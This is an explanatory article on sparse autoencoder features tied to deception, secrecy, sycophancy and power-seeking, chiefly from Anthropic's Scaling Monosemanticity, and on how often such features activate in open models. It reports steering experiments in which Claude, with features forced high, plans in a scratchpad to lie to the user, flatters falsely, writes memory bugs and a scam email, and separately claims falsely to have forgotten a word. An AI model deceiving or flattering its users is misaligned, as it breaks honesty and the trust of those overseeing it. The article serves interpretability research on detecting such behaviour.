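# Safety-relevant features found by sparse autoencoders and how often they activate

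## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what does its activation frequency measure?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret, called features. One feature might respond to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another to security holes in computer code. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues), published by the AI company Anthropic in May 2024, described millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Some respond to text about deception, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with people to please them), power-seeking and secrecy. The researchers called these features safety-relevant because the text that activates them concerns ways AI could cause harm.

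SAE features, including safety-relevant ones, are inactive on most text. Whether that inactivity is reassuring, worrying or uninformative depends on what a feature is and what one counts when measuring how often it activates.

### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a stack of layers, and at every layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the model's activation at that point. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later layers use what earlier layers added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this description. Halfway through the model, the residual stream holds the combined output of the first half of the layers.

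Interpreting an activation one number at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to expect a single number in the residual stream to mean anything by itself.

### Concepts as directions, and more concepts than dimensions

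SAEs are based on two hypotheses about how a model stores concepts. A concept here is any idea present in text, whether or not an SAE has a feature for it.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present, and an activation with several concepts is the weighted sum of their directions. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

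Under the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, because when one concept is present, others with overlapping directions look faintly present too. This does little harm if each concept is rare, since two overlapping concepts will seldom occur on the same token.

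*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a tiny network that had to represent five artificial concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A method for undoing superposition therefore has to assume that nearly every concept is absent from nearly every token.

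Neither hypothesis is settled for large models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a recent survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), discusses evidence that days of the week and months lie on circles, which a single direction cannot capture. It adds that correlated one-dimensional concepts could produce the same shape. An SAE will return a reconstruction whether or not its assumptions hold. The survey also cites a result in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A feature with a tidy description may correspond to something the model represents, but showing that the model uses it requires further tests.

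### How the autoencoder works

Call the activation for one token **x**, a list of *D* numbers, which Templeton and colleagues first rescale so that its average squared length equals *D*. The SAE has *F* features, with *F* much larger than *D*. Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature *i*:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

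Here **W**<sup>enc</sup> holds one pattern of *D* numbers per feature. The dot product of a feature's pattern and the activation is large when the two point the same way. The bias *b* shifts the result, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A feature is active on a token when its strength is above zero.

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths alone:

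$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

Each feature *i* contributes its own direction, **d**<sub>*i*</sub>, multiplied by its strength, and **c** is a constant offset. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \big( f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_1 \rVert + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_F \rVert \big)\Big]$$

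The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second, known as an L1 penalty, adds up the strengths of all active features, each multiplied by the length of that feature's direction. The coefficient λ (5 in these runs) sets how much that sum counts. Without the multiplication by length, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Using more features improves the reconstruction but raises the penalty, so the trained autoencoder describes each token with a few features out of a very large pool.

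𝔼 denotes an average over the training text. SAE training doesn't use a list of concepts to find, so a direction for secrecy becomes a feature only if including it lowers the average loss.

The L1 penalty penalises the strength of active features as well as their number, so training systematically underestimates their strength. Later designs control L0, the average number of features active on one token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used a TopK rule, which keeps the *k* strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 by setting *k*. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used the JumpReLU design, which learns a threshold for each feature during training, treats any strength below it as zero, and penalises the number of active features directly.

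These choices affect any count of activations, because a weak response that counts as active under plain ReLU may fall below a JumpReLU threshold. Gemma Scope 2, a large open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses JumpReLU. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained its SAEs to target L0 values between 10 and 150 (*Gemma Scope 2*). Google DeepMind released the collection even though the team had by then deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

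### The three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Researchers call an SAE's full set of features its dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs with dictionaries of different sizes on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, is reconstruction error that the features don't account for.

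Many features never activated. The team defined a feature as dead if it did not activate on any token in a sample of 10 million, and as alive otherwise.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Alive (approx.) | The average alive feature is active on fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 token in 3,400 |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 token in 9,000 |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 token in 39,000 |

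The last column divides 300 by the number of alive features, which gives an upper limit on their average activation frequency. This works because L0, the average number of features active on a token, equals the sum of all the features' activation frequencies and stays below 300. As the dictionary grows, the average feature must therefore activate less often. A safety-relevant feature in the 34M dictionary that activates on one token in 50,000 would not be unusual.

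Some features counted as dead may just be extremely rare. A feature that activates on average once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of not activating in a sample of 10 million, if its activations are independent. But most dead features probably result from how the autoencoder was trained. Gao and colleagues, who used the same definition, found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. They reduced the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 by initializing the encoder better and adding a loss term that trained dead features to predict the reconstruction error. The roughly 22 million dead features in Anthropic's largest dictionary are therefore poor evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet had no more concepts to find.

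### What activation frequency counts

The activation frequency of a feature, also called its density, is the share of tokens on which it is active:

$$p_i = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathbb{1}\big(f_i(t) > 0\big)\right]$$

The bracket is 1 when feature *i* is active on token *t* and 0 when it is not, and the average runs over a body of text 𝒟, so the frequency depends on the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) computes each feature's frequency separately for every language to identify features specific to one language. Similarly, a secrecy feature will have different frequencies in web pages, requests for cooking advice and spy novels, so a frequency means little unless the text sample is also given.

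Activation frequency varies widely among the features in a dictionary. Researchers often call a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, the cut-off used in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 were dense. A few dense features raise the average frequency, so the typical feature activates less often than the average. McDougall and colleagues eliminated every dense feature by adding a training penalty on high-frequency features.

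The formula also counts weak and strong activations equally, although they can differ greatly in meaning. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, a convenient case because software can recognise the characters. Arabic script made up 25% of the tokens on which the feature was barely active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

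The 1M dictionary contains a feature, number 268551, that Templeton and colleagues describe as representing secrecy or discreetness. Someone worried about a secretive AI might want to know any of the following:

- how often the feature activates, as a share of tokens;
- how often secrecy occurs as a concept in the text;
- how often the model itself behaves secretively, as a share of its conversations;
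- how often the feature activates when the model does behave secretively.

The activation frequency answers only the first, although it has an exact relation to the concept frequency. Let sensitivity be the share of the concept's tokens on which the feature is active, and specificity the share of the feature's active tokens on which the concept is present (statisticians would call this precision). Multiplying activation frequency by specificity gives the share of tokens with both feature and concept, and so does multiplying concept frequency by sensitivity. Hence:

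$$\text{activation frequency} = \text{concept frequency} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}$$

Bricken and colleagues measured how closely one feature tracked Arabic script. The script made up 0.13% of training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. If the feature had been active on every Arabic token, it would have been active on 0.16% of all tokens. But it was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic-script feature was active. Estimating the amount of Arabic from the first feature alone could therefore give too low a figure. This comparison is harder for secrecy, because no alphabet marks it and a person or another model has to judge which passages count.

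Activation of the secrecy feature does not by itself show that the model is hiding something. The text that most strongly activates the feature includes lines about black-ops teams, an anonymous donation to a synagogue and secret court orders. All of this text is about people and institutions, not a model's own secrecy. A model summarising a spy novel may activate the feature on every page while being entirely open with its user.

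One experiment connects the feature to behavior. The researchers fixed it at five times its highest observed strength while the model ran, a technique known as steering, and Claude wrote out a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. This shows that strong steering can produce secretive output, but not whether the feature is active when a model conceals something without steering, or how often models do that. Templeton and colleagues themselves distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying.

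A feature can be rare per token and activate every time a behaviour occurs, yet still activate mostly on harmless text. As a hypothetical example, suppose the secrecy feature activates at random on one in 10,000 tokens of innocent conversation, and each conversation is 500 tokens long. About 5% of innocent conversations will then activate it at least once. Suppose also that the model conceals something in one conversation in 10,000, and that the feature activates every time. Only about one in 500 of the conversations that activate the feature would involve concealment.

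The equation also separates two explanations for a deception feature that rarely activates. The concept frequency may be low because the text contains little deception, or the sensitivity may be low because the SAE has split deception among several features or left part of it in the reconstruction error. The same two explanations apply when the dictionary has no deception feature at all. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries before they get a feature of their own, so scarcity in the data is a plausible cause, but a method that fails to isolate a common concept would also leave the feature missing. The difference matters because more text about deception or a larger dictionary might help if the concept is rare in the data, but not if the method failed to isolate it.

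## Which safety-relevant features were found in Claude 3 Sonnet?

Templeton and colleagues published an appendix of 90 features that they considered potentially relevant to safety, each with an identifying number and a short description. The largest groups concern bias and misinformation (14 features), weapons of mass destruction and other catastrophes (14), the dangers of AI (11), dangerous or criminal behavior (11), and deception and social manipulation (10). Smaller groups cover power-seeking, hateful language, software exploits, situational awareness, politics and the model's representation of itself. The researchers discuss other features only in the main text, including those for sycophantic praise and secrecy.

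Claude wrote most of the feature descriptions, and the group headings fit some features only loosely. For example, the deception group includes a feature for text expressing any opinion or argument. The five features under "situational awareness" are about things like spying on someone, suddenly feeling uneasy and understanding a double meaning, whereas in AI safety the term usually means a model's knowledge that it is an AI and of whether someone is testing it.

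Several entries are also near-duplicates. The 34M dictionary has one feature for "Biological weapons, viruses, and bioweapons", another for mentions of biological weapons and bioterrorism, and a third for discussion of the threat of biological weapons. The number of features on a subject is therefore a poor measure of how many concepts the model represents.

### The text that activates the main features

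The table shows the eight features most directly relevant to whether a model might deceive, flatter or seek power. The prefix of each feature's number shows which dictionary the feature came from. For every feature except the last, the researchers printed five excerpts, chosen from the 20 texts that activated it most strongly.

| Feature | Number | What the excerpts contain |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic praise | 1M/847723 | A toast to the Emperor Nero, a servant praising his master's wisdom, someone addressed as "your Czarness" |
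| Secrecy or discreetness | 1M/268551 | Black-ops teams, an anonymous donation, secret court orders, blood that must flow only in the shadows |
| Influence and manipulation | 34M/21750411 | How to stay on a boss's radar, the way to a man's heart, getting back on a bureau chief's good side |
| Treacherous turns | 34M/29589962 | A bait-and-switch by a company's buyer, a platform that adds advertising once it dominates, a prosecutor free to break a promise after a confession |
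| Biding time and hiding strength | 34M/24580545 | Revenge postponed for years, an army still too weak to fight, fighters waiting for their moment |
| Self-improving AI | 34M/18151534 | Arguments about AI systems that program better AI systems |
| Internal conflicts and dilemmas | 1M/284095 | A man in a "terrible quandary", someone who feels torn, a writer of two minds about an arbitration clause |
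| Openness and honesty | 1M/560566 | No excerpts printed |

Most of this text is fiction or describes ordinary human life. Many of the excerpts look like film dialogue or internet forum comments. Excluding the self-improving AI feature, the features with printed text have 30 excerpts in total, and none mentions an AI system.

The name "treacherous turns" could easily mislead readers. In AI safety, a treacherous turn is a scenario in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. The feature's excerpts are about business deals, advertising and a woman who might skip out as soon as things go her way. The appendix describes the feature as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event", which fits the excerpts better.

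The human subject matter partly reflects the source of the examples, which the researchers took from The Pile and Common Crawl, two public collections of text. Neither this sample nor the SAEs' training data contained any of the conversations between a human and an assistant that Anthropic uses to fine-tune Claude. A feature whose top examples are toasts to emperors might activate just as strongly when Claude flatters a user, but these excerpts could not have shown that.

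A name based on a feature's strongest examples may also fail to describe most of its activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique, gives the Golden Gate Bridge feature as an example. It estimates by eye from a graph that the description fits only the very strong activations, fewer than 10% of the total, and that the feature is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge.

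Templeton and colleagues had checked this feature and three other simple ones by having a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, score roughly 1,000 activations of each from 0 (the description was unrelated to the text) to 3 (it fitted cleanly). Strong activations scored well, and weak ones scored lower. The researchers were not too concerned about the weak ones because the largest activations have the most effect on model behavior.

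That defense is reasonable for steering but weaker for frequency, since a count of activations includes all the weak ones. The researchers chose those four features because they were easy to interpret, and reported no such scores for secrecy, biding time or the other features in the table. They found no rigorous way to measure sensitivity, but they checked that the Golden Gate Bridge feature activates on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

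### How the researchers found the features

The dictionaries contain too many features to inspect one by one, so the researchers started with concepts they cared about and searched for matching features.

The researchers mainly looked for features by giving the model a single sentence about a concept, picking a token and checking which features were most active on it. To see quickly what each feature might stand for, they used automatic labels, which a language model writes based on the text that activates the feature. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature was the one for the bridge itself. The next four were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks.

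On many prompts, though, the most active features concern punctuation, syntax or other details unrelated to the concept. The researchers therefore used sets of prompts, keeping only the features that were active on every prompt about the concept and often removing any that were also active on contrasting prompts without it. They sometimes had Claude write the prompts, for instance by asking it for examples of AIs pretending to be good. For the feature that activates on insecure code, they collected a small set of secure and vulnerable programs and fitted a linear classifier to distinguish the two using feature activity.

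One search of this kind compared questions to Claude about itself, such as "What is it like to be you?" and "How do you feel?", with a question about the weather. It found features for ghosts and souls, being trapped, service work, and saying "I'm fine" without meaning it. Another was for AI becoming self-aware, escaping human control and threatening humanity. Templeton and colleagues warn that this last feature doesn't imply that the model has malicious goals. A model might, for example, use a feature about harmful AI while explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless.

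Once the researchers had one useful feature, they could look for others that point in a similar direction. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which for two features *i* and *j* is

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_j \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. One region near the internal-conflict feature holds features about balancing trade-offs, next to others about opposing principles and legal conflict. Features about emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt lie further away. In its announcement of the work, Anthropic also mentions nearby features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances and the phrase "catch-22". These related features illustrate why a single feature rarely covers everything a person would call inner conflict.

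All these searches find features that respond to a concept, or that resemble such a feature. To find features that affect the model's choice of words, the researchers used attribution. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and higher scores make a token more likely. Attribution estimates how much a feature contributes to the gap between the scores of two candidate tokens, *a* and *b*:

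$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\Big(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\big(\text{logit}_a - \text{logit}_b\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ measures how the gap changes with small changes in the activation **x**. Its dot product with **d**<sub>*i*</sub> is how fast the gap changes as **x** moves along the feature's direction. Multiplying this by the feature's strength estimates how much the gap would shrink if the feature were switched off.

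"Scaling Monosemanticity" estimated how much each feature contributed to Claude's next word, "cannot", after Claude had begun its reply to a request for instructions on making methamphetamine with "I". The largest contribution came from a general feature for harm, which was also active on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. Its activity here was a good sign because it contributed to a refusal.

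In two test prompts, a feature's strength was a poor guide to its influence on the output. The researchers switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much the output changed. This change had a correlation of only 0.12 with the feature's strength, against about 0.81 with its attribution. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was among the five with the most effect on the answer but ranked only 70th by strength. Most of the searches for safety-relevant features looked at the most active features, so they could easily have missed others with a large effect on the output.

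The search was targeted, so it can't be used to estimate how many safety-relevant features the dictionaries contain or what share of all features they make up. A concept may be missing from the list because no feature for it exists or because nobody looked for one. The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They expected that extracting every feature from every layer with their methods would take more computing power than training the model had.

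*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* is more critical. Its author doubts that the method can reliably find a feature named in advance, or every feature in an area such as safety, and argues that Anthropic's own results are ample evidence of failure. The catalogue doesn't settle the dispute because it doesn't give a success rate. To measure one, the researchers would have had to list safety concepts before searching and then report how many had a feature.

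### Turning features up

Activating text cannot show that a feature affects what the model writes, since in principle a feature could respond consistently to something and have no function. The researchers tested this by steering. They split the model's activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, changed one feature's strength in the reconstruction, put the error back unaltered and let the later layers run on the result. In the notation used earlier, this amounts to

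$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(k\,m_i - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is the highest strength the feature reached on the SAE's training data and *k* is the multiple the researchers chose. On a token where the feature is normally inactive, *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(**x**) is zero, so steering adds *k* times the feature's maximum along its direction. The standard procedure did this at every token.

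In one example, a user claims to have come up with a new saying, "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, Claude replied that the saying was well known and dated back to at least the 1800s. With the sycophantic-praise feature set to five times its maximum activation, Claude called the user "an unmatched genius" and predicted that the saying would go down in history as one of the greatest ever spoken.

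In the secrecy experiment described earlier, Claude wrote its plan to lie in a scratchpad, a space in which it could reason before answering.

Steering the insecure-code feature, again at five times its maximum, also made Claude write two bugs into a short C program that copies the text "Hello, World!". Without steering, Claude reserved 14 bytes of memory, 13 for the characters and one for the marker that ends the text. With steering, it reserved only 13, so the copy overran the memory by one byte, a classic security bug. It also left out the line that frees the memory.

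Claude normally refused to write an email asking someone to send the user money. When the researchers raised the scam-email feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude wrote an urgent appeal for $1,000,000. When they raised a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, Claude alternated between writing racist abuse and condemning itself for it. The researchers found this unnerving, but describe it as forcing the model to do something its training had taught it to strongly resist.

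### Asking Claude to forget a word

In the most informative case, the researchers first told Claude a word and asked it to forget it, without any steering. Claude reliably claimed to have forgotten the word. This was false, because the word remained in the conversation that the model processes to produce each new token.

The researchers then looked at which features were active immediately before Claude's final reply and found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they raised it to twice its maximum before the reply, Claude now revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget information. Raising the openness and honesty feature also produced an accurate answer.

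In this example, unlike the other steering examples, the researchers had seen a feature activate while the model was saying something untrue. The feature was one for internal conflict, and they don't report that any of the deception features was active at that point. They consider the discovery an advantage of SAEs, because they might not have thought to look for internal conflict in advance, and a classifier trained to detect one chosen concept finds only that concept. But someone watching only the features labeled as deception could have missed this case.

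A single prompt is weak evidence that the internal-conflict feature can detect dishonesty. The researchers did not report how often it activates before true answers, and it activates most strongly on text in which people describe honest dilemmas. A detector based on it would presumably be triggered whenever Claude discussed a hard choice.

Whether the original answer was deceptive is also debatable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024), at first found it odd to want to correct the answer, because playing along with the request seemed right. He then accepted another commentator's argument that the answer was plainly dishonest, though only in that it went along with a social fiction. A person who promises to forget an embarrassing remark does something similar. Results from this prompt may not carry over to a model that misleads its user to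 gain something.

### The limits of steering

In every example above with a stated multiple, the researchers set the feature beyond the highest strength they had observed, because interesting results typically required it. They suspected this was because steering changes only one feature, whereas in ordinary text several related features would probably be active together. The multiple needed varied by feature, and they mostly tried multiples between −10 and 10. At extremes such as 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token indefinitely.

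The sycophancy experiment therefore shows that the later layers produce flattery when the feature is set to five times its maximum activation, but not what the feature does at natural strengths, when it is active on a few tokens alongside neighboring features. An activation that large may have effects that a normal one does not, so the feature might contribute little to Claude's everyday politeness.

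Anthropic concluded from the steering results that the features shape the model's behavior as well as correlate with concepts in the text. There is a good case for a modest version of that claim, because steering produced coherent outputs that matched the features' descriptions, which disruption alone would not explain. Steering directions built from just one or two pairs of examples also failed in five of the seven cases where the researchers compared them with features.

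However, the researchers printed individual outputs without saying how many features they had tried to steer or how often the result matched the description. Anthropic's follow-up five months later, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), describes the original experiments as qualitative. Mowshowitz also asked how much of the paper was demonstration and how much showed typical results.

### How much the researchers claimed

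Templeton and colleagues wrote that the mere existence of these features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. Their distinction between knowing about lies and actually lying applies to all of the features. Anthropic likewise said the sycophantic praise feature means that Claude could be sycophantic, not that it will be.

The researchers expected to find such features because a model's training text contains many stories of betrayal, yes-men and killer robots. Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that the features have to exist. People deceive each other and think about deception all the time, so a model that didn't represent deception would be bad at predicting what they write. If he is right, finding a deception feature is almost no evidence about whether a model deceives. Failing to find one would be more surprising, and would probably mean the dictionary had missed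 it, since a capable model almost certainly represents the idea somehow.

The researchers claimed only that many of the features were plausibly useful for safety, and said they had not shown that any of them was. They also warned that an SAE might group fine-grained concepts about AI or dishonesty arbitrarily, so that a different grouping would change some of the results. A feature's effect on the model's output might also differ from what its activating text suggests. They had seen no evidence of either problem, but had run too few experiments to rule them out.

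According to "Scaling Monosemanticity", the more interesting question is when the features activate. The paper lists situations to study, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), questions about Claude's goals and values, and sleeper agents (models that researchers deliberately train to behave well until a particular trigger appears).

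## How often do these features activate in ordinary text and conversation?

Anthropic has not published activation frequencies for Claude 3 Sonnet's safety-relevant features in any convenient form, and the main text of "Scaling Monosemanticity" gives none. The paper's online feature browser shows more sample text for each feature, grouped into evenly spaced intervals of activation strength. "Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity" suggests adding the share of activations that falls in each interval. Without those shares, readers can see text that weakly activates the secrecy feature but can't tell how common weak activations are.

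Measured frequencies are easier to find for open models, which anyone can download. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, has a page for each feature with an automatically generated label and the feature's activation frequency on a stated sample of text. The page also lists the tokens whose scores would rise most if the feature's direction were applied directly to the model's output. Readers can use these tokens as a rough check on the label.

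### Measured frequencies in open models

The features below have promoted tokens that fit their subject at least loosely.

| Subject (promoted tokens) | Model and layer | Dictionary size | Text sample | Active on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and misinformation ("lied", "concealing", code fragments) | Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned, layer 20 | 16,384 | The Pile, 3.1 million tokens | 0.459%, 1 token in 220 | Neuronpedia |
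| Secrecy ("secret", "secrets") | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 16,384 | The Pile, 3.1 million tokens | 0.279%, 1 in 360 | Neuronpedia |
| Secrecy and concealment ("hiding", "conceal") | Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | 16,384 | The Pile, 4.7 million tokens | 0.176%, 1 in 570 | Neuronpedia |
| Deception ("deception", "lying") | Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned, layer 34 | 262,000 | Chat, 122 million tokens | 0.135%, 1 in 740 | Neuronpedia |
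| Lying ("lie", "lies", "lying") | Gemma 2 2B, layer 3 | 16,384 | The Pile | 0.099%, 1 in 1,000 | Neuronpedia |
| Lying ("lie", "lies", "lying") | Gemma 2 2B, layer 2 | 16,384 | The Pile | 0.052%, 1 in 1,900 | Neuronpedia |
| "Will not lie" ("say", "admit") | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, layer 50 | Not stated, over 33,000 | Chat, 1.3 million tokens | 0.014%, 1 in 7,100 | Neuronpedia |

The Gemma 2 features come from Gemma Scope. The Llama feature comes from an SAE that the interpretability company Goodfire released in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The Gemma 3 feature comes from a transcoder in Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts the output of part of a layer from that part's input, so its frequencies are only roughly comparable to those of SAE features.

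These examples are not a random sample of safety-relevant features, but they show that a deception or secrecy feature can be fairly common. At 1 token in 360, the secrecy feature would be active about once a page.

The two "lying" features may also activate on text that has nothing to do with dishonesty. The tokens they promote would fit both "the village lies to the north" and "he lies to his wife".

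Other labels look wrong. Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, has a feature labeled as references to deception or lies, in a layer 23 dictionary of 32,768 features. It is active on 0.015% of tokens in SlimPajama, a public text collection. But the tokens Neuronpedia lists it as promoting include "utenant", "berman" and "chten", which continue the words "Lieutenant", "Lieberman" and "Liechtenstein". The feature probably responds to the letters "Lie" at the start of a name or title.

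A wrong label can make deception look more or less common than it is. Neuronpedia lists a Gemma 2 9B feature for "various forms of deception or manipulation" (layer 9, 16,384 features) that is active on 1.999% of tokens in The Pile, or about 1 in 50, a higher rate than any feature in the table. The tokens it promotes are word beginnings such as "squ", "sp" and "dis", and six of the top ten start with "s", so the feature may have more to do with spelling than with manipulation.

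Neuronpedia labels one Gemma Scope 2 feature "understanding and lying" and reports that it is active on only 0.001% of chat tokens. The feature comes from a 262,000-feature SAE at layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B, and none of the tokens it promotes concerns lying. A transcoder feature labeled "scam" at layer 46, active on 0.002% of tokens in the same chat sample, also promotes only tokens unrelated to its label. These mismatches are a good reason not to treat 0.001% as the frequency of lying, although they don't prove the labels wrong, because a feature can affect the output indirectly through later layers.

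Activation rates for flattery and power-seeking are harder to estimate. The closest feature to flattery is one for congratulation and praise, from a Llama Scope dictionary of 131,000 features at layer 9. Neuronpedia shows it as active on 0.011% of SlimPajama tokens. However, praise is mostly sincere, and the tokens this feature promotes are also unrelated fragments. The examples include no feature for power-seeking.

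### Are these features rarer than average?

Almost every SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, so it is fairer to compare the 9B secrecy feature's frequency of 0.279% with the average for its dictionary, which is again L0 divided by the number of alive features. This SAE has an L0 of 114. If all its 16,384 features are alive, the average one is active on 0.70% of tokens, so the secrecy feature is active about 40% as often as average. The same calculation gives 42% for the secrecy and concealment feature in the 2B model and 83% for the deception and misinformation feature.

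These features activate somewhat less often than average. They may still activate more often than the typical feature, because a few very common features raise the average. For example, one feature active on 30% of tokens adds as much to L0 as about 107 features like the secrecy one.

*ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing text that activates a chosen feature, classifies activation frequencies as low or high. For Gemma Scope, frequencies below 0.1% are low and those above 0.5% are high, so both secrecy features and the deception and misinformation feature fall in between. The benchmark scales these limits to dictionary size, and for Llama Scope's dictionaries of 131,000 features they are 0.012% and 0.061%. A frequency that counts as low for Gemma Scope can therefore count as high for Llama Scope.

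For the same model and text, features in a larger dictionary activate less often on average because a similar number of activations is divided among more features. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the average feature activated on at most 1 token in 3,400 in the 1M dictionary and at most 1 in 39,000 in the 34M dictionary. This difference does not mean that deception became 11 times rarer in the text.

Suppose a small dictionary has one deception feature, active on 1 token in 1,000. In a larger dictionary, ten narrower features might replace it, for fraud, white lies, disguises and so on. If they divide the same tokens equally, each is active on 1 token in 10,000, although the text contains the same amount of deception. Comparing the two dictionaries requires counting the tokens on which at least one of the ten is active.

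For the same reason, the Gemma percentages don't apply to Claude. If Claude's secrecy feature were also active 40% as often as the average feature in its dictionary, it would be active on at most about 1 token in 8,500. This is only a guess, since the ratio may differ between models.

### How much text does a measurement need?

Rare features need large samples. If a feature is active on a share *f* of tokens, and each token is an independent draw, the chance that it stays inactive throughout a sample of *N* tokens is

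$$P(\text{inactive throughout}) = (1-f)^N \approx e^{-fN}$$

A feature that activates on 1 token in 10 million has a 37% chance of never activating in 10 million tokens, the sample Anthropic used to decide which features were dead. Ruling out a frequency of *f* or higher with 95% confidence takes about 3/*f* tokens without an activation, because the chance of seeing none in *N* tokens, *e*<sup>−*fN*</sup>, must be 0.05 or less. Ten million tokens without an activation rule out frequencies above roughly 1 in 3.3 million. Ruling out 1 in a billion would take 3 billion tokens.

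Activations come in bursts, so a real sample is less informative than one of the same size in which activations are independent. A passage about a conspiracy might activate a secrecy feature on ten tokens in a row, and the next thousand passages might not activate it at all. If a feature activates on an average of 1 in 10 million tokens, its chance of never appearing in a sample of 10 million tokens is 37% if activations are independent and about 90% if they always come in runs of ten.

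Sampling error is small for most features in the table. The 9B secrecy feature, for example, was active on nearly 9,000 tokens of its sample. But the "will not lie" feature was active on only about 180 tokens. If those tokens came in runs of ten, they represent about 18 passages, and the feature's true frequency could easily be a quarter higher or lower.

Frequencies for rare features are also imprecise, because Neuronpedia displays them to only three decimal places. One Gemma Scope 2 feature, whose label concerns web programming tools, appears as active on 0.000% of chat tokens, which could mean any frequency below 1 in 200,000. In a sample of 122 million tokens, such a feature could still have been active up to about 600 times.

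### Weak activations, layers and the choice of text

One could count only the tokens on which a feature reaches, say, half its maximum strength, rather than every token on which it activates, however weakly. If the critique's estimate for the Golden Gate Bridge feature is right, counting only the activations that clearly fit its name would cut its frequency by more than 90%.

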